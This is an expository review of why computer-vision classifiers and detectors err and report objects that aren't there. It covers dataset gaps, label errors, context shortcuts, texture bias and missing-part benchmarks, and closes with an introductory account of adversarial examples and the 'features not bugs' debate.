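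Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built a harder test, ImageNet-A, from ordinary photographs that a standard network gets wrong. They downloaded pictures from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, deleted any that their ResNet-50 classifiers labelled correctly, and picked clear ones from the rest by hand. For dragonflies, they kept 80 of 81,413 pictures. The set has 7,500 pictures in 200 classes. A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.2% of them correctly, whereas ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on normal pictures of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues put the accuracy of the graduate students who helped build the set at about 90%.

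The 2.2% is a poor guide to how often a ResNet-50 fails in everyday use, because the set consists of pictures that such networks had already got wrong. The failures of networks with other designs are more informative, because those networks played no part in the selection. DenseNet-121, for example, got about 2% of the pictures right.

### Missing lookalikes

The training data for a person detector needs to include pictures of things that look like people but aren't. Without them, a rule such as "upright, with something round on top" may separate all the people in the training pictures from the background, in which case training does not push the network toward a stricter rule.

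One wildlife-camera practitioner, who had processed millions of pictures, said that detectors mistook streaks left by rain or spider webs for people. The practitioner thought the model had learned to recognise a person as a roughly vertical shape with a lump on top and angled parts at the sides, so a slanting streak could pass for an arm. Better models made the mistake less often, but a detector with about 59 million parameters still made it, sometimes with very high confidence. This is one person's account and gives no error counts, and the explanation is based on looking at the pictures rather than on an experiment.

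Hendrycks and colleagues had a similar impression after looking through tens of thousands of candidate pictures for ImageNet-A. Classifiers seemed to confuse thin lines spreading out from a point with harvestmen, the long-legged relatives of spiders. This fits the results of Wu and colleagues, who removed most false detections by training on lookalikes marked as background. Their experiment is better evidence of the cause because they changed the training pictures and then counted the errors.

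### Wrong labels

A network can also learn the wrong thing from incorrect labels, even if it has plenty of suitable images. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in the test sets of ten popular datasets, six of them image datasets. They used a model's predictions to flag doubtful labels. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged example (only a sample for the two largest datasets), and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

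On ImageNet, the model flagged 5,440 of 50,000 pictures, and the workers rejected the labels of 2,916, or 5.8% of the full set. This figure is a minimum, because nobody checked the pictures that the model had not flagged. The workers agreed on a different label for 1,428 of the 2,916. They judged that both the original label and the model's suggestion applied to 597, and that neither applied to 293. Error rates in the other image collections ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to an estimated 10% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches.

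Later audits of the same 50,000 pictures found more errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found that 33.3% of the pictures showed objects from more than one class, 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes, and about 12% of the labels were wrong. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), a review of earlier audits, includes an estimate that about 20% of the labels were wrong. The estimates probably differ partly because the audits used different rules for what counts as wrong when a picture shows several objects.

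Most of these audits concern test pictures, but labelling mistakes probably affect training too. A network can partly average out random mistakes over many pictures, but if annotators regularly confuse two kinds of animal, it learns the confusion. Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this on the mislabelled ImageNet test pictures. Large models such as NASNet did better on them than the small ResNet-18 when judged by the original labels, but worse when judged by the corrected ones. Since the models had not trained on these pictures, they must have picked up similar mistakes from the training set. The effect was too small to change the ranking of models on ImageNet as a whole.

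The results of Volkov and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their corrected labels raised the measured accuracy of models trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2%, but that of multimodal language models by 5–6%. One likely reason is that the ImageNet-trained models had learned the annotators' habits, so the original labels counted some of their mistakes as correct.

Wrong labels in a test set also make models look worse than they are. According to *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025), recent models score 83–85% on the original ImageNet labels and 91–93% on a cleaner version. The problem is worse in tests made up of difficult pictures, because models that identify a mislabeled picture correctly are marked wrong, which makes the picture seem difficult. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a test set of 10,980 difficult pictures. Of the 5,464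 that could be matched to a carefully checked version of ImageNet, 32% had no correct label.

ImageNet-A also consists of pictures that a model misclassified, so some of its labels may be wrong. However, its creators reviewed each picture by hand, and the best recent model agrees with more than 92% of the labels. Unless that model has learned the same mistakes, few of the labels can be wrong.

### Objects that nobody labelled

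Yang, Liang and Carin (2020) explain in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* that standard detector training treats every region without a labeled box as background, including regions where an annotator missed an object. Suppose an annotator overlooks a woman at the far end of a street, and the detector puts a box around her with an objectness score of 0.9. Because no labeled box matches it, the training program sets the target score to 0. The penalty is then −ln(1 − 0.9), or about 2.3, compared with about 0.1 if the detector had given her a score of 0.1. Training therefore lowers the score of a correct detection, most strongly when the detector is most confident.

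Other pictures, in which annotators did box women like her, raise the score again. *Self-supervised Robust Object Detectors from Partially Labelled Datasets* (2020) describes these conflicting signals in YOLO detectors. If annotators box 70% of the people who look a certain way and skip the other 30% at random, the average cross-entropy penalty is lowest at a score of 0.7, however clearly each person appears. If they skip 80% of distant pedestrians, the penalty for a distant pedestrian is lowest at a score of 0.2, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 will miss nearly all of them.

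The harm from missing labels depends on the type of detector. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) examines two-stage designs such as Faster R-CNN, where the first stage is affected little because few of the background regions it trains on closely fit an unlabelled object. The second stage is affected more because it trains on the regions that the first stage passes on, which often contain the objects that annotators missed.

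Many objects in well-known datasets have no label. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that careful re-annotation increased the number of labelled objects by 60% in KITTI and 40% in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, mainly by adding objects that the original annotators had missed. The KITTI figure includes objects in areas that those annotators had marked to be ignored. Engineers can leave such areas out of training, so some of the missing labels may not have introduced errors into a detector's training.

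Missing boxes also distort measurements of hallucination. If a detector finds a real pedestrian whom the annotators skipped, the evaluation counts the detection as a false positive. A count of "hallucinated" objects on KITTI or COCO could therefore include many real ones unless someone checks the detections against the images.

### Whether more data cures the problem

The best evidence that scale helps comes from ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the two tests that older models failed. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models at Meta on 5.4 billion pictures with text from the web, then on 22 million videos. These models classify pictures "zero-shot", comparing each picture with a short text for each class and choosing the closest match, without training on the test's own categories. The largest model scored 88.2% on the ObjectNet classes that are also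 in ImageNet, and 79.0% on all 313 ObjectNet classes. It scored 92.6% on ImageNet-A, slightly above the estimate for the graduate students.

| Model | Main training pictures | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50 with extra pretraining | About 14 million | 11.4% |
| ResNet-152 with Res2Net blocks | 1.3 million | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a transformer | 1.3 million | 28.2% |
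| Perception Encoder, smallest | 5.4 billion | 62.4% |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 5.4 billion | 92.6% |

The first four results are from Hendrycks and colleagues and the other two from Bolya and colleagues. They show that the data were only partly to blame for the poor early scores. Training ResNet-50 on ten times as many pictures raised its score by about 9 points, while better designs trained on the original 1.3 million gained 20 points or more. The two Perception Encoder models were trained on the same pictures as each other but scored 30 points apart. Their vision parts have about 0.1 billion and 1.9 billion parameters, and they take images at different resolutions. The gap in scores matters for a battery-powered camera, which may only be able to run a small model.

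A larger collection of training pictures is not always better. Bolya and colleagues trained a 0.3-billion-parameter model on 5.4 billion pictures, and it scored 89.0% on ImageNet-A. A SigLIP2 model of the same size, trained on 10 billion pictures, scored 84.3%. *IronViT* (2026) retested similar models and reported 90.2% and 85.6%. The difference seems to come from how engineers choose the pictures and run the training.

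Some of the gains since 2019 could come from training on web collections that include the test pictures, since ImageNet-A came from public websites. That is unlikely to be the main explanation, because scores also rose on ObjectNet, which consists of new photographs taken in people's homes. For large models, scale combined with better training seems to have solved most of the problem of unusual poses and hard photographs, at least as these tests measure it.

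Models do much worse on rare things. On iNaturalist 2017, a test of telling species apart, the largest Perception Encoder model scored 41.1%, compared with 96.9% on a test of 101 common dishes. The largest SigLIP2 model in the comparison scored 31.5% on the species test. Rarity explains only part of the gap, because many species also look alike and the species test has far more classes.

Progress on rare cases is also likely to be slow. Barbu and colleagues cite evidence that performance rises with the logarithm of dataset size, so each tenfold increase yields roughly the same gain. If going from 1 million to 10 million pictures adds 5 points, the next 5 points require 100 million. Something that appears once in 100 million web pictures would appear only about 54 times in 5.4 billion, and those pictures might not have useful text.

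More data of the same kind helps even less with the other faults. In the camera-trap experiment, doubling the number of pictures from old sites barely improved performance at new ones. If annotators keep skipping distant pedestrians, a detector trained on ten times as many street pictures will still learn to give distant pedestrians low scores.

### Choosing what to add

Collecting new pictures helps most when engineers know where the system will be used. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) proposes using a general animal detector to find the animals, then training a classifier on a fairly small set of labelled pictures from the new region. This makes sense because, in the earlier results, detection carried over to new sites much better than classification did.

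Engineers can also search for the pictures they lack. *IronViT* starts with sample pictures of a subject and a short text about it, then searches a large unlabelled collection for pictures that closely match both. This added about 1.5 million pictures to a training set that ended up with 46.4 million. Such a search can increase the share of a rare subject, but it can't find conditions that nobody has photographed.

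Training on hard examples works well against a specific, recurring error, as with the horse pictures, but is less useful when the errors have many causes. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the rest, where it still got less than 2% right. That 80% is only about 30 pictures per class, and a dragonfly might be hard to recognise because of its colour in one picture and its position in another.

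Collecting hard examples automatically is risky if the labels are incomplete. Many training programs use confident detections with no matching box as background examples, but these may be real objects that an annotator missed. *An Iterative Labeling Method for Annotating Fisheries Imagery* (2022) deals with this by leaving high-scoring unlabelled regions out of training. It also adds explicit "background" labels and reports that they raise precision. Someone still has to check that regions marked "background" contain no fish.

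Training on altered and synthetic images has had mixed results. Bolya and colleagues gained 2.4 points on ObjectNet by randomly cropping and flipping pictures and changing their brightness, without changing the training collection. Hendrycks and colleagues tested several alterations on ImageNet-A. The best, pasting part of one picture into another, raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.2% to 7.3%, while repainting the training pictures in the style of artworks added only 0.13 points. Hein and colleagues trained on noise images, which helped mainly with pictures unlike the training set.

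Synthetic lookalikes might work better against false detections. The wildlife-camera practitioner planned to make composite pictures of upright objects such as bags, with broom handles sticking out sideways, and train the detector not to label them as people. The practitioner had not yet tried this. The test would have to use real streaks, because Barbu and colleagues warn that simulated pictures are much easier for models than real ones.

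## Context and shortcuts that stand in for the object

A detector can report an object when nothing in the picture resembles it, because the object usually appears in similar surroundings. For example, it can report a saddle on a bicycle's bare seat post because nearly every seat post in the training pictures has a saddle on top. This differs from labeling a rain streak "person", where the streak is shaped somewhat like a person.

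### Adding up the evidence

In a simplified model, a detector's raw score for a label is s = o + c, where o is the evidence from the object's own pixels and c is the evidence from the surrounding pixels. The sigmoid function converts the raw score into a confidence score, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), so a raw score of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5.

Suppose a clearly visible saddle adds 3 to the score for "saddle" and a missing one subtracts 1. A bicycle around the spot where the saddle would be adds 2, and a workbench there subtracts 2.

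| Scene | Object evidence | Context evidence | Raw score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saddle on a bicycle | +3 | +2 | 5 | 0.99 |
| Bicycle with a bare seat post | −1 | +2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Saddle on a workbench | +3 | −2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Empty workbench | −1 | −2 | −3 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports a saddle on the bare seat post, even though the pixels there are evidence against one. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes this hallucination but also makes the detector miss the real saddle on the workbench. No threshold can separate the two, because the total score does not show where the evidence came from.

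The context evidence reflects how often things appear together in the training pictures. If 88 of 100 bicycles have a saddle, the odds of a saddle on a bicycle are about 7.3 to 1. The natural logarithm of 7.3 is 2.0, the value in the table. Training with cross-entropy rewards a network for using these odds. The bicycle frame is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label "saddle" in the training data but doesn't make it true.

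### How the surroundings get into the box

In many detectors, a box around a bicycle's seat post can still include information about the rest of the bicycle, because the detector takes the box's contents from the network's features instead of from the photograph. Each layer combines numbers from neighbouring positions, so after dozens of layers a feature at the seat post depends on pixels from a large part of the image.

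*Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2022) compared detectors that differ in whether and when they cut out candidate regions. R-CNN, an early detector, cuts each region out of the photograph before the network processes it. Its successor, Faster R-CNN, cuts the region out of the network's features, and YOLO doesn't cut anything out.

The researchers built a small network of each kind and tested it on images made of four pictures of clothing. Each network had to tell whether the top-left picture showed a pullover or a shirt. In the "always matched" condition, a pullover always appeared with a dress, a coat and a bag, and a shirt with trousers, a sandal and an ankle boot. In the last condition, the researchers trained the networks on these pairings, then swapped the pairings for the test. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

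| Other three pictures | Region cut from the image (R-CNN) | Region cut from the features (Faster R-CNN) | No cutting (YOLO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 87.9 | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| Random | 87.9 | 86.7 | 83.7 |
| Matched 75% of the time | 87.9 | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| Always matched | 87.9 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Swapped after training | 87.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

After the swap, the YOLO-style network got every picture wrong, even though the pullover or shirt was in plain view. The error depended on both the training data and the network's design, because all three networks trained on the same misleading pictures but only two could use the misleading part. The test is extreme, since real surroundings rarely predict an object perfectly and a shirt looks a lot like a pullover.

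The researchers also tested full-sized detectors on COCO photographs, blacking out either the object or everything around it. YOLOv3 was 4.7 percentage points more accurate with the object hidden than with the surroundings hidden. Both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN could still identify hidden traffic lights, but their accuracy on hidden dogs and fire hydrants dropped by more than 70%. Some of the accuracy on hidden objects may come from the black rectangle, which shows the object's size and proportions.

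### Missing bicycle parts

The DelftBikes experiment of Kayhan and colleagues involves this kind of context. Detectors reported between 32% and almost 80% of missing bicycle parts as present. All the photographs show a bicycle from the side, and drawing each of the 22 parts at its average position and size produced something that looked like a bicycle. About two-thirds of the parts were intact or damaged and the rest were absent or hidden, so a program that reported every part as present without using the image would be right about two-thirds of the time.

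The training labels left out missing parts, so the networks probably trained on some bare seat posts as background. But these were a tiny share of the background, and nothing marked them as places where a saddle was missing.

Most of the false boxes were near the missing part's expected location. RetinaNet still produced boxes for 62% of missing parts when only boxes that overlapped the expected location with an IoU of at least 0.1 were counted.

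Average precision can hide such errors because it depends on how a detector ranks its boxes. Suppose a test set has 100 saddles. A detector finds 90 of them with scores above 0.8, but it also puts 20 boxes on bare seat posts with scores between 0.3 and 0.7. Precision stays at 100% until recall reaches 90%, and the 20 false boxes all rank below the correct ones, so the average precision is 0.90 with or without them. But an inspector who uses a threshold of 0.25 would pass 20 bicycles that have no saddle.

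The cost-weighted score that Kayhan and colleagues proposed counts these errors directly. Faster R-CNN found 83% of the present parts (at an IoU of 0.5) and reported 28% of the missing ones (at 0.1), which gives

F = (1.01 × 0.83 × 0.72) / (0.01 × 0.72 + 0.83) = 0.604 / 0.837 = 0.72

RetinaNet found more of the present parts, 90%, but scored much lower because of its 62% on missing parts.

This difference may arise because RetinaNet counted weaker detections, since it found 99% of the present parts when position did not matter. RetinaNet, like YOLO, also does not cut regions out of the features, but that may not explain the difference. Kayhan and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier to answer yes or no for each part. Even with the whole picture available, it reported only 32% of the missing parts as present and found 91% of the present ones, almost the same as Faster R-CNN.

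Annotators drew a box where an absent part would most likely have been, so the positions of missing parts were also partly guesswork. Kayhan and colleagues acknowledge this and find the close overlap between detectors and annotators even more surprising because of it. It seems less surprising if both relied on the same knowledge of where saddles go.

DelftBikes later became a public challenge, which ran from 2021 to 2023 and scored entries by average precision (Bruintjes, Lengyel and colleagues, 2025, *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors*). The winners of the edition reported in *VIPriors 2* (2022) raised the score from a baseline of 25.8% to 30.5%, measured on available parts. These rankings don't show whether the newer detectors reported fewer parts that weren't there.

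Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested newer models more closely in *MissingBench-Verified*. They edited one expected part, such as an aeroplane's engines, out of each of 118 photographs and asked whether the part was visible. Ten large vision-language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each found the part in at least 93% of the original photographs, but correctly answered "not visible" for only 44% to 75% of the edited ones.

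The same test included OWLv2, a detector that searches for whatever object a user names. At its default threshold it correctly reported nothing in 84% of the edited photographs, but it found the part in only 47% of the originals. With a lower threshold it found the part in 80% of the originals but also wrongly reported it in 58% of the edited photographs. Context does not explain all of these errors, because in some of them OWLv2 confused similar things, such as when it labelled a drinking fountain's bubbler hole as a drain hole.

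### Backgrounds

Researchers separate the effect of an object from that of its background by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them into others. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) did this with ImageNet pictures sorted into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. Classifiers trained only on pictures with the objects removed correctly labelled about 40–50% of ordinary test pictures, compared with 11% for guessing.

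Standard classifiers depend partly on backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet got 82.3% right when each object was on a background from its own class and 76.3% right when the background came from a random class. For a ResNet-50 trained only on the nine classes being tested, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 75.6%.

For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. The researchers searched many backgrounds for each object, so this figure doesn't show how common misleading backgrounds are. Still, the most misleading insect background fooled the classifier on 52% of the objects that were not insects.

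Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet models were less affected by mismatched backgrounds, but later models are still affected. Bersch, Tran and Roig (*How Far Is Too Far?*, 2026) tested 35 models, including transformers and CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text. They pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds and ranked the pairings by how much trained classifiers' representations of the pasted object differed from those of the background's original object. Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the least related pairings than for the most related ones.

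Accuracy declined on average, but on some backgrounds, more often human surroundings than natural ones, it rose as the pairing became stranger. Measures of distance based on word meanings also gave different curves.

Bersch and colleagues removed the objects from images and showed the backgrounds to six representative models. The models' first choice was the missing object 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. These answers are hallucinations, although a classifier cannot answer "nothing". The 13.3% figure could be slightly too high because a neural network filled the holes left by the objects, under human supervision. Xiao and colleagues avoided such networks because one might, for example, fill a gap in a flower with an insect.

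Vision-language models show the same dependence when asked whether an object is present. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to list things that often appear with an object, then a detector to sort photographs by whether they contained those things. Llama 3.2 recognised a fire hydrant in 96% of street scenes but only 83% of unusual settings such as warehouses. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

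Averaged over the COCO classes, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects when a cue that usually appears with them was in the image and 67.6% when it was not, and it falsely reported absent objects 26 times as often when the cue was present. These figures are close to the worst case, because Hosseini and colleagues started with 32 possible cues for each object and kept the one with the largest effect. A 26-fold increase can also start from a very low rate, so false reports may still be uncommon.

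### Texture and shape

A shortcut can also be part of the object itself, such as its surface texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. Three convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the older standard design, chose it less often: AlexNet 42.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

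The paper was very influential, but Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found several problems with its test. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the image than the shape did. It also included colours and pieces of outline from the object it came from. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

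Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time. They either smoothed away texture or disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid of squares and shuffling them. The table shows the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 grid shuffled | 6 × 6 grid shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
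| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| CLIP | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

The basic ResNet-50 did much worse on pictures shuffled in a 6 × 6 grid than on smoothed pictures. Shuffling small squares leaves most of the texture intact, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have done well on the shuffled pictures. Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks like ResNet-50 depend mostly on local shape (small pieces of outline). Their method is also imperfect, because shuffling creates false edges between squares and smoothing leaves some texture behind.

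"Texture bias" therefore seems to be the wrong name for a real difference between older networks and people. The difference is much smaller in newer models, and CLIP almost matches people in this test. However, all the models that Burgert and colleagues compared have fewer than 90 million parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current models. In the same study, networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

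### When context is good evidence

Removing context altogether would be a mistake for most uses. Suppose a distant shape is so blurred that its pixels fit a person and a post equally well, so the object evidence is 0 and the confidence that it is a person is 0.5. If a pedestrian crossing adds 1.5 to the evidence, that confidence rises to 0.82. If a roof subtracts 3 instead, the confidence falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Both changes make the detector more accurate if people are that common on crossings and that rare on roofs.

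Xiao and colleagues note that human vision also uses backgrounds, which may be necessary when an object is blurred or distorted. In the COCO experiment, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 were most accurate with about 100 pixels of surroundings on each side of the object. *Context in object detection* (2025), a systematic review, describes detectors that use context to improve accuracy in cluttered scenes, including one that uses it to reduce false positives.

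Context helps far more often than it hurts on ordinary photographs. One classifier that Xiao and colleagues tested needed the background to label 35% of the test pictures correctly, while the background misled it on about 3%.

Context only shows how often an object appears in such a place, not whether it is there this time. This matters especially in inspection, where the goal is to find the exceptions. When a saddle is missing, the rest of the bicycle still suggests that one is there, so the context favours the wrong answer in every case that the inspector wants to find. If 88 of 100 bicycles have saddles, a program that always reports a saddle is right 88% of the time but finds none of the 12 that are missing.

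Whether the spot is visible also matters. If a bag covers the seat post, a confidence of 0.88 that there is a saddle is reasonable, but if the bare post is in plain view, the image shows that the saddle is missing, and a high score means that the network gives the pixels too little weight. The DelftBikes figures count hidden and absent parts together, so they don't separate reasonable guesses from this error.

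### Breaking the link in training

The most direct remedy is to train on images whose backgrounds don't help identify the object. Xiao and colleagues trained one classifier on objects pasted onto random backgrounds and another on the same number of ordinary pictures. The table shows both classifiers' accuracy in percent.

| Test pictures | Trained on ordinary pictures | Trained on random backgrounds |
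|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0 | 73.2 |
| Pasted onto a background from the same class | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| Pasted onto a random background | 53.6 | 71.5 |
| Pasted onto a background from a different class | 48.8 | 71.1 |

Accuracy on mismatched backgrounds rose by 18 to 22 points, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by almost 13. Most of this drop seems to come from the pasting rather than the loss of context. A third classifier, trained on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class, could still use the background but scored only 75.0% on ordinary pictures. The random backgrounds may therefore account for only about 2 points of the drop.

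Xiao and colleagues increased the training set 16-fold with data of the same kind, but the accuracy gap between matching and random backgrounds hardly changed. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points.

Geirhos and colleagues tried to break the link between texture and label by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a random painting. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time, up from 22% with ordinary training, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones brought accuracy to 76.7%, slightly above the original 76.1%. It also raised the mean average precision of a detector built on the network from 70.7% to 75.1%.

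Greater reliance on shape probably did not cause the improvement in Geirhos and colleagues' detector. The network trained only on repainted pictures relied heavily on shape, yet its detection score was 70.6%, no better than the original network's. The extra variety in the mixed training set may matter more.

### Reweighting and training on absence

Engineers can also keep the pictures they have and give the rare combinations more weight in training. With 88 saddles for every 12 bare seat posts, counting each bare post 7.3 times gives the two groups equal weight. A bicycle frame then no longer helps predict whether there is a saddle, so its contribution in the earlier example falls from +2 to 0. The confidence for the bare seat post drops from 0.73 to 0.27, below the threshold. But the confidence for a real saddle in deep shadow, whose pixels contribute −0.5, also drops, from 0.82 to 0.38,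 so the detector now misses it.

A related method adjusts the weights given to pictures during training to improve performance on whichever group is doing worst. Xiao and colleagues describe its use on Waterbirds, a test in which researchers pasted land birds and water birds onto land and water backgrounds. They point out that someone must specify the misleading correlation in advance. The rare group must also contain enough pictures, since a network can memorise a handful of heavily weighted ones.

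Engineers can train a network to recognise missing parts by using pictures labelled with the parts that are missing. Real examples are scarce, so Piano, Pratticò and colleagues (2023) generated 39,200 synthetic pictures of 2,800 bicycles for *Bent & Broken Bicycles*. Their program removed saddles, pedals, handlebars and wheels at random and recorded which were gone. Because the removal was random, the network can't infer from the rest of the bicycle whether a particular part is there. They also trained on real photographs, but used only the labels for bent and broken frames, so the network learned about missing parts from the synthetic pictures alone.

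The yes-or-no classifier from the DelftBikes experiment suggests that explicit labels are not enough on their own. Training penalised it for answering "yes" about a missing part, but it still did so for 32% of missing parts. NegAwareQwen, a vision-language model, had been fine-tuned to notice missing parts in generated images where the gap was easy to see. On the edited photographs in *MissingBench-Verified*, it recognised only 42.5% of the absences, fewer than any of the ten general models. It may have learned to spot only obvious gaps, although its smaller size could also explain the result.

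### Corrections after training

Some corrections do not change the trained model. Bersch and colleagues examined the internals of a transformer that divides each image into small patches, and found images where many patches indicated the right object but the final answer was wrong. Using the patches to re-rank the model's answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points. It fixed 9.4 errors of this type for every correct answer it made wrong. They measured this on the images they had used to develop the method, so the gain on new images may be smaller. The method also helps only when the object is present, because re-ranking labels cannot produce the answer "nothing".

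Hosseini and colleagues tried changing the question, asking vision-language models to reason first, and warning them about the misleading cue, but none of these made much difference. On the edited photographs in *MissingBench-Verified*, telling a model that a detector had not found the part in question had effects on accuracy ranging from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 25. Letting three of the models crop the image and adjust its contrast raised accuracy by at most 5 points. One model cropped the picture to the tail of an aeroplane, where the horizontal stabiliser was clearly missing, and concluded that the crop had cut it off.

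## False objects created on purpose

People can deliberately make a vision system detect objects that aren't there, either by making small changes to an image or by putting a picture of an object where a camera will see it. Researchers study these methods both for security and because they reveal which patterns a network relies on.

### Small changes that alter the answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Unlike the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues, which did not have to resemble anything, an adversarial example typically starts as an ordinary photograph and still looks like one afterwards.

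Training lowers the loss (the penalty for wrong answers) by adjusting the network's weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture so that the loss rises:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ with |δ<sub>i</sub>| ≤ ε

Here x is the picture, y is its correct label, L is the loss, and δ<sub>i</sub> is the change to one colour value. ε limits the size of each change. At a common setting of 8/255, no colour value changes by more than 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

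*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The model classified 94.1% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but only 3.7% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 3 steps, and 0.7% when the limit was 8 steps. These errors are misclassifications, but similar methods can also produce hallucinations. For example, a printed poster can make a detector report a traffic sign that isn't there.

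### How small changes add up

Crawford and colleagues trace one early explanation to a 2015 paper by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, which proposed that networks respond almost linearly to small changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose a linear model calculates a raw score for "dog" by multiplying each number by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and adding the results, and a picture of a dog scores 4, which the sigmoid function converts to 98% confidence. If an attacker moves every number by 8/255 in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255 = 9.6, to −5.6, and the confidence drops to 0.4%.

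If the directions are random instead, most of the changes cancel out. The score typically moves by only about 0.17, and the confidence stays near 98%. In this model, camera noise of the same size would almost never cause the error, so a network's weakness against an attacker poorly predicts how often it will fail by accident.

The arithmetic shows how tiny changes can add up, but not why a network gives weight to patterns that tiny changes can reverse.

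### Real patterns that people do not use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the patterns adversarial examples exploit are real. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still correlates after the worst small change an attacker can make. A dog's ears are probably both useful and robust. A faint texture might be useful but not robust, because a change too small to see can reverse it. Standard training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

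To test this, they altered each training picture until a trained network classified it as something else. For example, they altered a picture of a dog until the network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these seemingly mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The table gives the new network's accuracy in percent.

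| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered towards a class set by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The fixed-rule result is the most convincing, even though its accuracy is the lowest. If the rule labels every dog "cat", a network that learned the visible shapes would call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. To reach 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, the network must have learned from the invisible alterations, which must therefore resemble something in real pictures of cats.

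This also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar data probably learn similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the network designs that had learned most from the altered pictures.

### Objections and later experiments

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected six comments on the work. Two commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were initially sceptical but reproduced the main result. Goh checked whether the alterations might contain faint traces of visible features. He found that such traces contributed a little to the random-class result, but found no sign of them in the fixed-rule result.

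Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples are instead "bugs", his word for quirks of one particular network. He made alterations that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way, and a new network trained on the altered pictures learned almost nothing useful about real pictures. The original team answered in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that it had never claimed that every adversarial example comes from useful features, only that fixing the bugs would not be enough.

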